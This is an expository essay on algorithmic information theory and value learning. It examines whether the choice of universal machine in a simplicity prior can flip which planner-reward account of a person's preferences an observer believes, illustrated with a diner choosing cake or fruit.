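# Does the choice of universal machine matter when human preferences are inferred by simplicity?

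## Preference models, program length and the invariance theorem

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have studied it since the 1940s as revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates a person's goal from their actions. Any behaviour fits many goals, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. One candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

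Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, measures information by the length of computer programs and defines the simplest explanation as the one with the shortest program. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and an explanation that takes ten lines in one language may take ten thousand in another. The invariance theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows that the measurements from any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object measured. Nobody disputes the theorem, but there is disagreement over whether a fixed number of bits can still decide between a plausible account of a person's wants and a perverse one.

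### Why the observer faces two unknowns

People do not always get what they want, or even pursue it, so an observer inferring their preferences also has to know how they turn wants into actions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act optimally, or nearly so, with random slips that are rarer the more reward they would lose. Random slips do little harm to the inference because they tend to average out. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that human errors are systematic. People forget, plan too few steps ahead, and let an irrelevant number they have just seen change what they will pay for chocolate. An observer who allows only for random slips will mistake these systematic errors for preferences.

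Armstrong and Mindermann leave open both what a person wants and how those wants lead to actions. Their model has a set of states, a set of possible actions and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state, so it describes what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise and those in which somebody manipulates or coerces the person. A *reward function* R assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, representing how much the person wants that action there. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's foresight, bias and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function together make a *planner-reward pair* (p, R), which is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

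They then assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, which no real observer does, to show how little this knowledge helps. Someone who already predicts every action correctly can learn nothing from watching further, so no observation will distinguish between two compatible pairs.

How many compatible pairs are there? Choose any reward function whatever, and let the planner be the one that ignores its input and always returns π. The pair is compatible. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Researchers had long known of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing about which action is best, which is harmless, and a single environment may fail to reveal what an optimal agent wants, which more environments can cure. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is harder to live with because it survives any number of environments. In the language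 of probability, the chance of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the right-hand side has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior probability for each planner.

An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about a person's preferences can have large *regret*, which is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function.

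Looking inside a person's head may not reveal their preferences. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong gives a small example. An agent has two buttons it can press, and an outsider has a third. The agent presses its first button until the outsider presses the third, then switches to its second, and switches back at the outsider's next press. That is the agent's entire program, yet it fits three readings of what the agent wants. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the outsider's press resembles coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the outsider's press frees it from a constraint. Or the outsider's press may simply change its tastes, in which case the agent is rational throughout.

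### One diner, several accounts

A diner eats at the same restaurant most evenings, and a waiter offers her cake or fruit. She takes the cake when she is tired, which is more often than not, and the fruit when she is rested. Her policy is π(tired) = cake and π(rested) = fruit.

Her friends would probably say that she wants to eat healthily and gives in when she is tired. Expressed as a pair, this account consists of a reward function R_h that ranks fruit above cake every evening, and a planner p_h that picks the dish with the higher reward when she is rested and picks cake regardless of reward when she is tired. This is the *intended pair*, the compatible pair that people would accept as a fair account of her wants and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "reasonable" but don't define the term formally, because doing so would probably amount to solving the problem.

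One can derive other compatible pairs mechanically from the policy, without any insight into the diner. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate* and construct three of them.

In the first, she wants cake whenever she takes it, and she chooses well. Let R_π give reward 1 to the action that the policy π prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The prescribed action is the only one with reward 1, so p_g(R_π) = π.

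We can just as easily model her as wanting to avoid the cake she takes and always choosing the worst option. The reward function is then −R_π, and the planner is −p_g, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The action π prescribes has reward −1 and all others have 0, so −p_g(−R_π) = π.

Alternatively, she wants nothing and acts by rote. In that case, the reward function is 0 everywhere, and the planner p_π returns her policy π for any reward function, so p_π(0) = π.

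The second of these pairs is the first with both signs reversed, and the same reversal works on every pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by

−p(R) = p(−R).

The planner −p, in other words, does with any wants what p would do with the opposite wants. Now negate the reward function as well. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π, and so (−p, −R) is compatible too. It is the *sign-flipped pair*. It predicts the same behaviour in every situation and ascribes the opposite wants. The intended pair has a flipped partner like any other, which gives the diner five accounts in all:

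| Pair | What the planner does | Tired: reward for cake / fruit | Rested: reward for cake / fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_g, R_π) | takes the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| (p_π, 0) | cake if tired, fruit if rested, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (p_h, R_h), intended | highest reward if rested, cake if tired | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
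| (−p_h, −R_h), its flip | lowest reward if rested, cake if tired | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 |

All five rows predict the same dessert orders but differ on which of her choices are mistakes. Regret is always zero for (p_g, R_π) and (p_π, 0), as Armstrong and Mindermann note, so she never errs on these accounts, while on (−p_g, −R_π) she errs by a full unit every time. Her lapses come on tired evenings under the intended account and on rested evenings under its flip, which implies that she gets what she wants by accident when she is tired. A friend who wished to help would act differently in each case: bring the cake sooner, keep each dish away from her in turn, do nothing, hide the cake when she looks tired, or hide the fruit when she does not.

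An account that reverses what a person wants does not always have to assume a perverse planner, one that pursues the opposite of its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be courting Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but Alice pursues her goal sensibly on either reading. Watching how she plays when she can see Bob's cards would help to tell these readings apart. It would not help with the sign-flipped pair, which matches her whole policy, including how she plays when Bob's cards are face up.

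A reader of Armstrong's essay raised a different objection in the comments. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich and had not stabbed himself, which he thought should be enough to rule out any account on which he wanted the stabbing. It is enough only if we also assume that people are not always anti-rational, because the flipped pair, in which he wants the stabbing but acts against his own preferences, predicts the sandwich too. Armstrong agreed that a little information of this sort rules out the particular pairs on his list. But he replied that a great many others remain, and that ruling them out one family at a time comes close to writing down the intended pair by hand. Simplicity looked attractive as a way to avoid such assumptions about people, or at least to make do with a single assumption that science uses everywhere.

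### Program length as a measure of simplicity

A *universal machine*, or reference machine, is a computer that can run every program of every other computer once it has a suitable interpreter, a program that carries out the other computer's instructions. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would qualify, as would any general-purpose programming language. Here, a machine and a language are the same thing. U and V stand for universal machines, and q stands for a program, since p already stands for a planner. Programs are strings of binary digits, and |q| is the length of q in bits.

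The programs of U must be *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) gives the words 0, 10, 110 and 111 as an example. A machine can detect that 110 is complete when it reads the last digit, so it needs no separate end marker. Real programming languages achieve the same result with instructions that open and close a program.

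With this in place, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x on the machine U is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

The output is strictly a string, but x can also stand for any object with a finite description, encoded as a string in some standard way. A planner-reward pair has such a description if the planner p and the reward function R are both computable. K_U(p, R) is then the length of the shortest program that outputs the encoded pair.

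Complexity becomes a rule of inference once it fixes how much credence each hypothesis gets before any evidence arrives. The *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis h the weight

w_U(h) = 2^(−K_U(h)).

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) presents this prior as a compromise between two maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, so every hypothesis with a program gets some weight. Occam's razor favours simpler explanations, so the weight halves with each additional bit of program length.

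The prefix-free condition ensures that these weights behave like probabilities. We can match each program q with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with q. The program 10, for example, gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. The interval for q has width 2^(−|q|), and two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. This never happens with prefix-free programs, so the widths add up to at most 1. The weights of the hypotheses do too, because each hypothesis has its own shortest program. Without the condition, the sum can be infinite. Bédard relates that Ray Solomonoff, who first had the idea of weighting strings by their programs, met this problem. A program that ignores whatever follows it counts again with every possible tail, and the 2^n tails of length n together contribute the same amount for every n.

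Apply the prior to the diner. Every compatible pair predicts her policy with certainty, so learning the policy eliminates the incompatible pairs and leaves the relative weights of the others where they were. For two compatible pairs a and b,

weight of a / weight of b = 2^(K_U(b) − K_U(a)).

The prior alone determines the ranking. If the program for b is ten bits longer than the program for a, then a is about a thousand times as probable.

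K_U is not computable. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for an object, but no general method can certify that the latest one is the shortest. The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty syllables". Suppose a program could compute K_U. Then a slightly longer program could search for the first string with complexity above some bound B and print it. Apart from a fixed overhead, the longer program needs only enough bits to state B, about 2 log B, which is far less than B when B is large. So a short program would have printed a string that by hypothesis has no short program. Because K_U can't be computed, arguments about the diner have to compare pairs by showing how many bits suffice to turn one into another.

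### The invariance theorem

All of these quantities carry the subscript U. How much would they change on another machine? Solomonoff in 1964, Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 arrived at the answer independently. Kolmogorov's version appears in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, in English translation), where he sets the algorithmic measure of information beside two older ones, which count possibilities or average over probabilities. In its usual form the theorem runs:

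For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof consists of putting an interpreter in front of a program. Since U is universal, there is a string i that makes U behave like V: for every program q, U(iq) = V(q). Let q be the shortest program for x on V. Then iq is a program for x on U, and its length is |i| + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U can only be as short or shorter, so

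K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|.

V is also universal, so it has an interpreter j for U's programs, and the same reasoning gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j|. Let c be the larger of |i| and |j|. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c doesn't either, which completes the proof. The length of the shortest interpreter from one machine to another is called the *translation constant*.

The proof requires that the interpreter go in front of an otherwise unchanged program, and the definition of "universal" used here includes this requirement. A computer whose programs must have every digit written twice could compute anything that U can, but its programs would be twice as long as U's, so the difference in length would grow with the program instead of staying within a constant.

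Lang notes in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor in the prior. The weight of a hypothesis on U is within a factor of 2^c of its weight on V. The ratio between the weights of two hypotheses can change more, because one may gain weight on the new machine while the other loses it. The difference K_U(b) − K_U(a) can differ from K_V(b) − K_V(a) by up to |i| + |j| bits, and the odds by a factor of up to 2^(|i| + |j|).

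The theorem mainly leaves open the size of the constant. Once two machines are named, c is a definite number that holds for all objects, but no single number works for all pairs of machines. For any machine U and any N, one can construct a machine V that runs a program of U only after reading N zeros. V is universal, and every complexity on V exceeds the one on U by exactly N. Switching to V does not affect preference inference, since adding the same N to the length of every hypothesis leaves the ratios of their prior probabilities unchanged. A change of machine matters only if it lengthens some programs more than others, which can happen. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) states that for any two strings one can construct a universal machine that reverses which of them is simpler.

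The constant depends a good deal on how machines are numbered and encoded, even when no machine was designed to cause trouble. In *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) prove the theorem with a machine that keeps a numbered list of all other machines. To make it imitate machine number e, one puts e zeros and a one in front of the program, so imitating machine number 1,000 adds 1,001 bits. A shorter code for e, which they also describe, reduces this to 21 bits. Moving machine 1,000 to the top of the list reduces it nearly to zero.

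In a passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov doubts that anyone could single out one machine without being arbitrary. He supposes, without offering a proof, that "reasonable" choices would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are negligible for his example, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. Hutter accepts far larger constants as reasonable, including 100 and perhaps even 2^30 (about a billion), but not 2^500.

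Both remarks concern the size of the constant relative to the object. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on a formal "language of thought" for describing sequences, likewise says that the constant becomes negligible for arbitrarily long sequences but that the choice of machine is a fundamental problem for short ones. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) stresses that the theorem gives no information about how fast the complexities on two machines come to agree, so the theorem doesn't determine how long a sequence must be for the constant to be negligible.

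A simplicity prior weighs hypotheses by the difference in their description lengths, however long the descriptions are. A difference of 200 bits amounts to odds of about 10^60 to one. A full description of someone's behaviour in every situation might run to many millions of bits, so a few hundred more or less would be negligible by Kolmogorov's standard. But the diner's intended pair shares most of its content with its rivals, and one of them, the flipped pair, differs from it by only two minus signs. The constant introduced by changing universal machines could therefore be a negligible share of each description and still be larger than the gap between them, so the choice of machine might matter when the hypotheses are accounts of what someone wants.

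## The view that evidence makes the choice of machine harmless

Two observers who measure simplicity on different universal machines start with different priors. If they then watch the same events, their forecasts converge, so after enough evidence the choice of machine hardly matters. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the convergence reply to worries about that choice. The reply rests on proved theorems about prediction, so its relevance here depends on whether they also cover the inference of preferences.

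### How many errors a bad choice can cause

Solomonoff's predictor forecasts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. It entertains every computable hypothesis about the sequence at once, weights each by the simplicity prior, and averages their forecasts. Suppose that some program really does generate the sequence x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, and let h be the hypothesis that this program is at work. Let ξ(x_1…x_n) be the probability that the weighted average gives to the first n symbols. Since h predicts every symbol with certainty, it contributes its full weight to the average however long the sequence grows:

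ξ(x_1…x_n) ≥ 2^(−K_U(h)).

The proof that Hutter gives of the error bound needs little more than this inequality. At step t the predictor gives the correct symbol some probability m_t, and 1 − m_t measures how far it fell short of certainty. Multiplying all the m_t together gives ξ(x_1…x_n). For any m between 0 and 1, 1 − m is at most −ln m, so

Σ_t (1 − m_t) ≤ −Σ_t ln m_t = −ln ξ(x_1…x_n) ≤ K_U(h) ln 2.

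The number on the right does not depend on n, so the predictor's total error stays below K_U(h) ln 2 however long it runs. Suppose the symbols are binary and the predictor always guesses the one it considers more likely. Then m_t is at most 1/2 whenever it guesses wrong, so each wrong guess adds at least 1/2 to the total error. The predictor therefore makes at most about 1.4 × K_U(h) wrong guesses in total.

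A change of machine can raise K_U(h) by at most the translation constant c, so it can raise the limit on lost bets by at most 1.4c. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the limit rises by at most about 1,400 bets over an endless sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that prediction works in this sense for any universal machine. The extra lost bets are few if, as Hutter holds, reasonable machines have moderate constants.

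The theory also allows for a person's choices to involve chance. If the sequence comes from a computable probability distribution μ, the expected sum of the squared gaps between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is also finite, at most about K_U(μ) ln 2. The predictor would learn that a diner takes the cake on four tired evenings out of five as surely as it would learn a strict rule. A better prior would not help much, because Hutter points out that a number of errors proportional to K_U(μ) is unavoidable for most distributions.

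Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add a result about the distant future. With probability 1, the largest gap between the predictor's probability and the true probability, over all events that the rest of the sequence might contain, shrinks to zero as the data come in. This includes events that are remote or complicated. Two predictors built on different machines therefore approach each other, because both approach the true probabilities.

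The choice of machine can still matter when the sequence is short. Neth asks what should follow a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so the prediction is another zero. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter and the prediction is a one. The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, in which "all emeralds are green" competes with "all emeralds are grue", where grue things are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for a short sequence, one can pick a machine to get any finite continuation as the prediction. They reply that the effect fades as the sequence lengthens, and that an observer can lengthen it immediately by putting background knowledge in front. They call machines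 with a built-in bias towards one complicated string a "philosophical nuisance", since nobody would build one without already knowing the string.

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory of physics and observers that relies on this robustness. In the theory, a universal machine fixes the probability of an observer's next experience, and the theory's statistical claims are only those that hold on every universal machine. They require the machine to stay the same as more data arrive, because somebody free to pick a new machine after each symbol could always find one that gives a high probability to an otherwise unlikely next symbol.

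Neth objects that the convergence reply applies only to the ideal predictor, which nobody can compute. Actual forecasts require a computable approximation, and different approximations do not always converge, which seriously limits the theorems' practical use. Preference inference, however, has a problem even with the ideal predictor.

Rathmanner and Hutter write that they concentrate on prediction because, from a purely practical point of view, the aim is to make effective decisions, and for this only the predictions matter, "not the models themselves". That is sensible for weather or share prices, but an assistant that can predict what the diner will order still has to determine whether the order is a mistake, and that depends on the model.

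### Why the odds between compatible pairs never move

Let a and b be two planner-reward pairs, and let D be a record of the situations a person has faced and what they did in each. Bayes' rule gives

P(a | D) / P(b | D) = [P(a) / P(b)] × [P(D | a) / P(D | b)].

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable each pair made the record.

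Two things produce the record. The world moves from one situation to the next, and the person acts. The pairs describe only the person, so the probabilities of the world's moves are the same under a and b and cancel out. That leaves the actions. If a and b are both compatible with the policy π, each gives probability 1 to the action π prescribes in every situation, so each observation contributes a factor of 1/1. If the person acts partly at random, and both pairs imply that she takes the cake with probability 0.8, the factor is 0.8/0.8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 after one observation and after a billion, and

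P(a | D) / P(b | D) = P(a) / P(b) = 2^(K_U(b) − K_U(a)).

The right-hand side depends on U but not on D, so if changing the machine changes the difference in length, the effect on the odds is permanent.

This doesn't contradict the error bound. The predictor's forecasts depend on the total weight of the pairs compatible with the true policy. Evidence shifts weight to those pairs from the others, but it doesn't change their weights relative to one another. As a toy example, consider the diner's intended account, its sign-flipped partner, and a third account that says she wants cake and wrongly predicts that she takes it every evening. Suppose their complexities are 4, 2 and 1 bits on machine U, and 2, 4 and 3 bits on machine V. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) The assistant then sees her order fruit on one rested evening.

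| | U, before | U, after | V, before | V, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended account | 8% | 20% | 57% | 80% |
| Sign-flipped account | 31% | 80% | 14% | 20% |
| Cake every evening | 62% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Forecast of fruit on the next rested evening | 38% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The forecasts on U and V start far apart but agree after a single evening. The odds between the intended account and its flip don't change over that evening. They stay at 1 to 4 on U and 4 to 1 on V.

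Suppose the assistant chooses the dessert itself and tries to maximise her expected reward. Cake is worth 0 on both surviving accounts, while fruit is worth 1 if the intended account is right and −1 if its flip is. The expected reward of serving fruit is therefore the probability of the intended account minus the probability of the flip, which is −0.6 on U and +0.6 on V. So the assistant using U serves her cake every evening, and the one using V serves her fruit. They would still do this after watching her for forty years, even though they would agree throughout about what she was going to do.

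Telling the assistant that she wants to eat healthily would not by itself settle the matter, because talking is also behaviour. A full policy specifies what she would say to any question, so every compatible pair predicts her answer. On the flipped account, that answer is one more action that works against what she wants. Her testimony can help only if the assistant already assumes that people tend to report their wants truthfully, and the simplicity prior does not include that assumption.

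The blog essay *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* treats complexity as a property of the object itself, on the grounds that machines differ only by a constant, and suggests that a learner that minimises complexity would end up close to the right specification of human values. It also claims that a learner must give equal posterior probability to two reward functions that its data cannot tell apart, but only the likelihoods are equal. The posterior odds stay at the prior odds, which are even only if the two reward functions are equally complex on the chosen machine. The essay later notes that an agent in this position will act on whichever reward function has the higher prior, which under a simplicity prior is the one with the shorter program on the chosen machine.

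### Two theories of gravity and two theories of a person

Physics also has rival theories of this kind, but they don't worry physicists. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents "Angel General Relativity", the theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Any result that refuted general relativity would also refute the angel theory, and no experiment could favour one over the other, so their relative probability stays as the prior set it.

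Most people would use Occam's razor to dismiss the angels. Armstrong points out that in physics it makes no practical difference whether they do, because an engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same orbits and launch the same satellites. If an unusual universal machine made the angel theory the shorter of the two, its users would lose nothing. The razor is useful in physics when theories agree on the data so far but may disagree later, and in those cases evidence can eventually correct a bad choice of machine.

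Two accounts of a person's preferences can also fit the same behaviour equally well, yet Armstrong stresses that they can have vastly different consequences once an AI is programmed to maximise those preferences. Commenters on the essay gave examples. A man who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or he may prefer to do without it but be unable to wake up otherwise, in which case a helpful assistant would wean him off it. The same man does not take heroin. An observer could reason that if he tried it, he would then act as if he wanted it very much, and conclude that his abstinence is a mistake. With a suitable account of his irrationality, this theory predicts his behaviour as well as the theory that he doesn't want heroin, but an assistant acting on it would bring him the drug.

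One commenter imagined an exception in the physics case, an agent that cares about angels. The choice between the two theories of gravity would matter to this agent although it changes no prediction, and the agent would even give up resources to stop anyone from tampering with its prior. An assistant that serves a person is always in this position, because its goal refers to what the person wants, and that is exactly the part of the model on which compatible pairs can differ.

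### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior can keep an agent from ever getting evidence against a bad hypothesis. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed by combining Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it weights all computable environments by a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

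To build what they call the dogmatic prior, start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, and any computable policy for the agent, however foolish. (The policy π now belongs to the agent, and no longer to a person under observation.) Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. Then choose a small number ε and mix the two:

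ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This new mixture is still universal, because it contains ξ and so every computable environment keeps some weight. Now let the agent follow π and collect a history of observations and rewards h. Along such a history ν and ξ make identical predictions, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and the posterior weight of ν is

½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1 / (1 + ε).

The history cancels out, just as the record D did for compatible pairs. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out 99% sure of hell and stays 99% sure however much experience it gains.

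The agent's belief about disobeying π also keeps it from gathering the experience that would change that belief. Under the dogmatic prior, disobeying π brings a reward of 0 with probability 0.99 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is less than 0.01. The expected value of obeying is the value that π has under ξ. As long as that exceeds 0.01, obeying is the only optimal action. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, with a policy π that gets every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and does worse than random guessing. The machine behind this prior is still close to an ordinary one in one respect, since it needs an interpreter of only seven bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01.

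The same paper confirms that AIXI's forecasts remain sound along the path it takes, and that its estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth. But AIXI's beliefs about actions it never tries need not converge, so the invariance that holds for prediction does not extend to its choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

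Preference inference is mathematically similar. In both cases, two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the observer sees, and the prior determines what the observer does. But the dogmatic agent could discover its mistake, because disobeying π once and receiving any reward would refute ν. Leike and Hutter therefore blame the failure on too little exploration. They describe an agent by Tor Lattimore that explores more and whose average performance approaches the optimum on any universal machine, though it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. Exploration can't help choose between compatible pairs in preference inference, because they make the same predictions in every situation an experimenter might devise.

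The comparison is also weaker because Leike and Hutter tailored their machine to the bad policy, and they recommend that others regard it as unnatural. Their theorem shows that universality alone does not guarantee good behaviour, but it does not show that an everyday programming language would produce a dogmatic agent. The frozen odds between compatible pairs occur on every universal machine, without any tailoring. The convergence theorems do not establish how lopsided those odds are on an everyday language.

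### Where evidence still corrects the machine

The convergence reply works for predictions of behaviour. An ideal observer that watches the diner long enough will predict her orders correctly whatever machine it uses, so a designer who only wants to know how many cakes to bake can ignore the choice. But the guarantee covers only what actually happens. An assistant that also influences events can fall into a version of the dogmatic agent's trap. If it is convinced that the diner would storm out when the cake ran out, it may never let the cake run out, and then it will never learn that she would have calmly taken the fruit. Exploration would help here, because the mistaken belief is about behaviour the assistant could observe.

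Evidence can also decide between preference models that disagree about observable behaviour, even when the choice of machine favours the worse one. Suppose this choice puts the better model 200 bits behind its rival. Each observation that is twice as probable under the better model as under its rival makes up one bit, so 200 such observations bring the two level and another ten put the better model ahead by about a thousand to one. If the rival rules out something that then happens, one observation is enough. Evidence could decide between the two readings of the poker player Alice in this way, because they imply different play once she can see Bob's cards.

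However, evidence can separate two models only if a situation comes up in which they predict different behavior. If two models of Alice differ only in what she does when Bob's cards are face up, and nobody ever turns the cards over, the models keep their prior odds.

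## The view that the machine decides between close rivals

If two preference models predict the same behaviour, the odds between them depend only on the difference between their program lengths, which can change with the universal machine. On one view, the choice of machine therefore determines which of two close rivals an observer believes. Two models are close rivals if their lengths differ by little compared with the length of a program that translates between the machines.

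### How large a lead has to be

Take two universal machines, U and V. Let a now stand for the length of the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs, and b for the length of the shortest one that lets V run U's. For every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b.

Let h_1 and h_2 be two preference models, and suppose that h_1 has the shorter program on U. Its lead is

G_U = K_U(h_2) − K_U(h_1).

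How much of this lead can disappear on V? The shortest program for h_1 may be longer on V, but by no more than b bits, and the shortest program for h_2 may be shorter, but by no more than a bits:

K_V(h_1) ≤ K_U(h_1) + b,

K_V(h_2) ≥ K_U(h_2) − a,

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

G_V ≥ G_U − (a + b).

The same argument with the two models swapped shows that the lead also cannot grow by more than a + b bits, so the two leads differ by at most a + b bits.

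The theorem therefore guarantees the same order on both machines only if the lead on one exceeds a + b. Suppose a is 200 and b is 300. If h_1 leads by 501 bits on U, it still leads by at least one bit on V, but if it leads by only 499, it may trail by one bit on V.

Some differences in description length are too large for a switch from U to V to reverse. Suppose a rival to the diner's intended account gives her a separate random reward for cake on each of 10,000 tired evenings, when her planner ignores rewards anyway. The rival predicts the same orders, so evidence will never count against it. But random numbers have no short description, so the rival needs at least 10,000 more bits than the intended account. Its description is longer on U, on V, and on any other machine whose translators to and from U have a combined length smaller than this difference.

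The inequality does not include the lengths of the models, so an eight-bit lead is no safer between two models of ten million bits each than between two models of a hundred bits. This is why the sign-flipped pair is such a troublesome rival.

### One bit for a chosen model

The inequality only limits what can happen. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes a machine that comes very close to the limit. He starts from an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no program on U_nice much shorter than itself. He then defines a second machine, U_bad, by three rules:

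- on the input 0, it outputs s;
- on an input 1y, it does whatever U_nice does on y;
- on any other input, it outputs nothing.

U_bad is universal, because any U_nice program runs on U_bad with a single 1 put in front of it. It also respects the prefix-free condition, since no other working program begins with 0. The chance that a random program outputs s is about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than one half on U_bad. Müller adds that U_bad looks unnatural, but that algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to decide which machine is the better choice.

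Now let s be the encoded description of the diner's intended pair. Suppose that on U_nice this pair takes 1,000,000 bits and its flip takes 999,992, so the flip leads by eight bits. On U_bad the intended pair takes one bit, and every other object takes one bit more than on U_nice. The flip therefore takes 999,993 bits, and the intended pair leads by 999,992 bits, a change of exactly a million bits.

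Translation takes far more bits in one direction than in the other. U_bad needs one bit to run U_nice's programs. To run U_bad's programs, U_nice needs an interpreter containing a description of s, which is about a million bits long, and a short routine for telling the two kinds of input apart. The sum of the two translation lengths exceeds the actual shift only by roughly the length of that routine, so no general bound can be much tighter than a + b. Müller tries to use this imbalance to rank machines.

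The construction works equally well for any other account. If s is the flip, the machine gives more than half of the prior to the view that the diner rests on fruit evenings only to thwart herself. The rivals can also be made longer without limit. If U_bad requires a thousand 1s in front of a U_nice program instead of one, each rival is a thousand bits longer than on U_nice, while the chosen account is still one bit long.

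Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such languages exist. They argue that simplicity fails to pick out the intended pair, but write that this argument is clearly false in a language that encodes the pair as the string 0 and gives all other pairs extremely long encodings. Müller's version shows that the other encodings can keep their original lengths, to within a bit, if the chosen pair's encoding becomes short enough.

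Rathmanner and Hutter's reply to such machines also applies here, because nobody could build this one without already having the intended pair to put in it. U_bad is also a strange language to program in. It can print the intended pair from one bit, but a program that begins with 1 has no access to the stored pair, so printing the same pair with two minus signs takes almost a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs exclude such machines because they cover only c-reasonable languages, in which simple operations like this double negation add few bits. If a machine had to store the answer to change the ranking, banning stored answers would make the choice of machine harmless.

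### Two small vocabularies

Two languages can disagree about a pair and its flip without storing anything about the diner. Consider a toy language in which every program is a row of tokens and every token takes four bits. Each token has a fixed number of arguments, so a machine can detect where a program ends. One part of the language describes planner-reward pairs, with the planner first and the reward function second. It includes these tokens:

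- "greedy", for the greedy planner p_g;
- "match", which turns a policy π into R_π, the reward function that rewards whatever π prescribes;
- "negate", which reverses the sign of the planner or reward function that comes after it.

This is language A. Language B has the same "negate" token, but it replaces "greedy" with "anti-greedy", which stands for the planner −p_g, and "match" with "mismatch", which turns π into −R_π. In both languages, the program for the diner's policy is 400 bits, or a hundred tokens, long.

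The rest is addition:

| Account | Program in A | Bits in A | Program in B | Bits in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_g, R_π): she wants what she takes | greedy, match, policy | 408 | negate, anti-greedy, negate, mismatch, policy | 416 |
| (−p_g, −R_π): she wants to avoid what she takes | negate, greedy, negate, match, policy | 416 | anti-greedy, mismatch, policy | 408 |

In A the first account is eight bits shorter, which makes it 2^8 = 256 times as probable as the second. In B the second is 256 times as probable as the first. If these two accounts were the only candidates, observers using A and B would both predict every order correctly, but the one using A would be 99.6% sure that the diner wants the dishes she orders, and the one using B would be 99.6% sure that she wants to avoid them.

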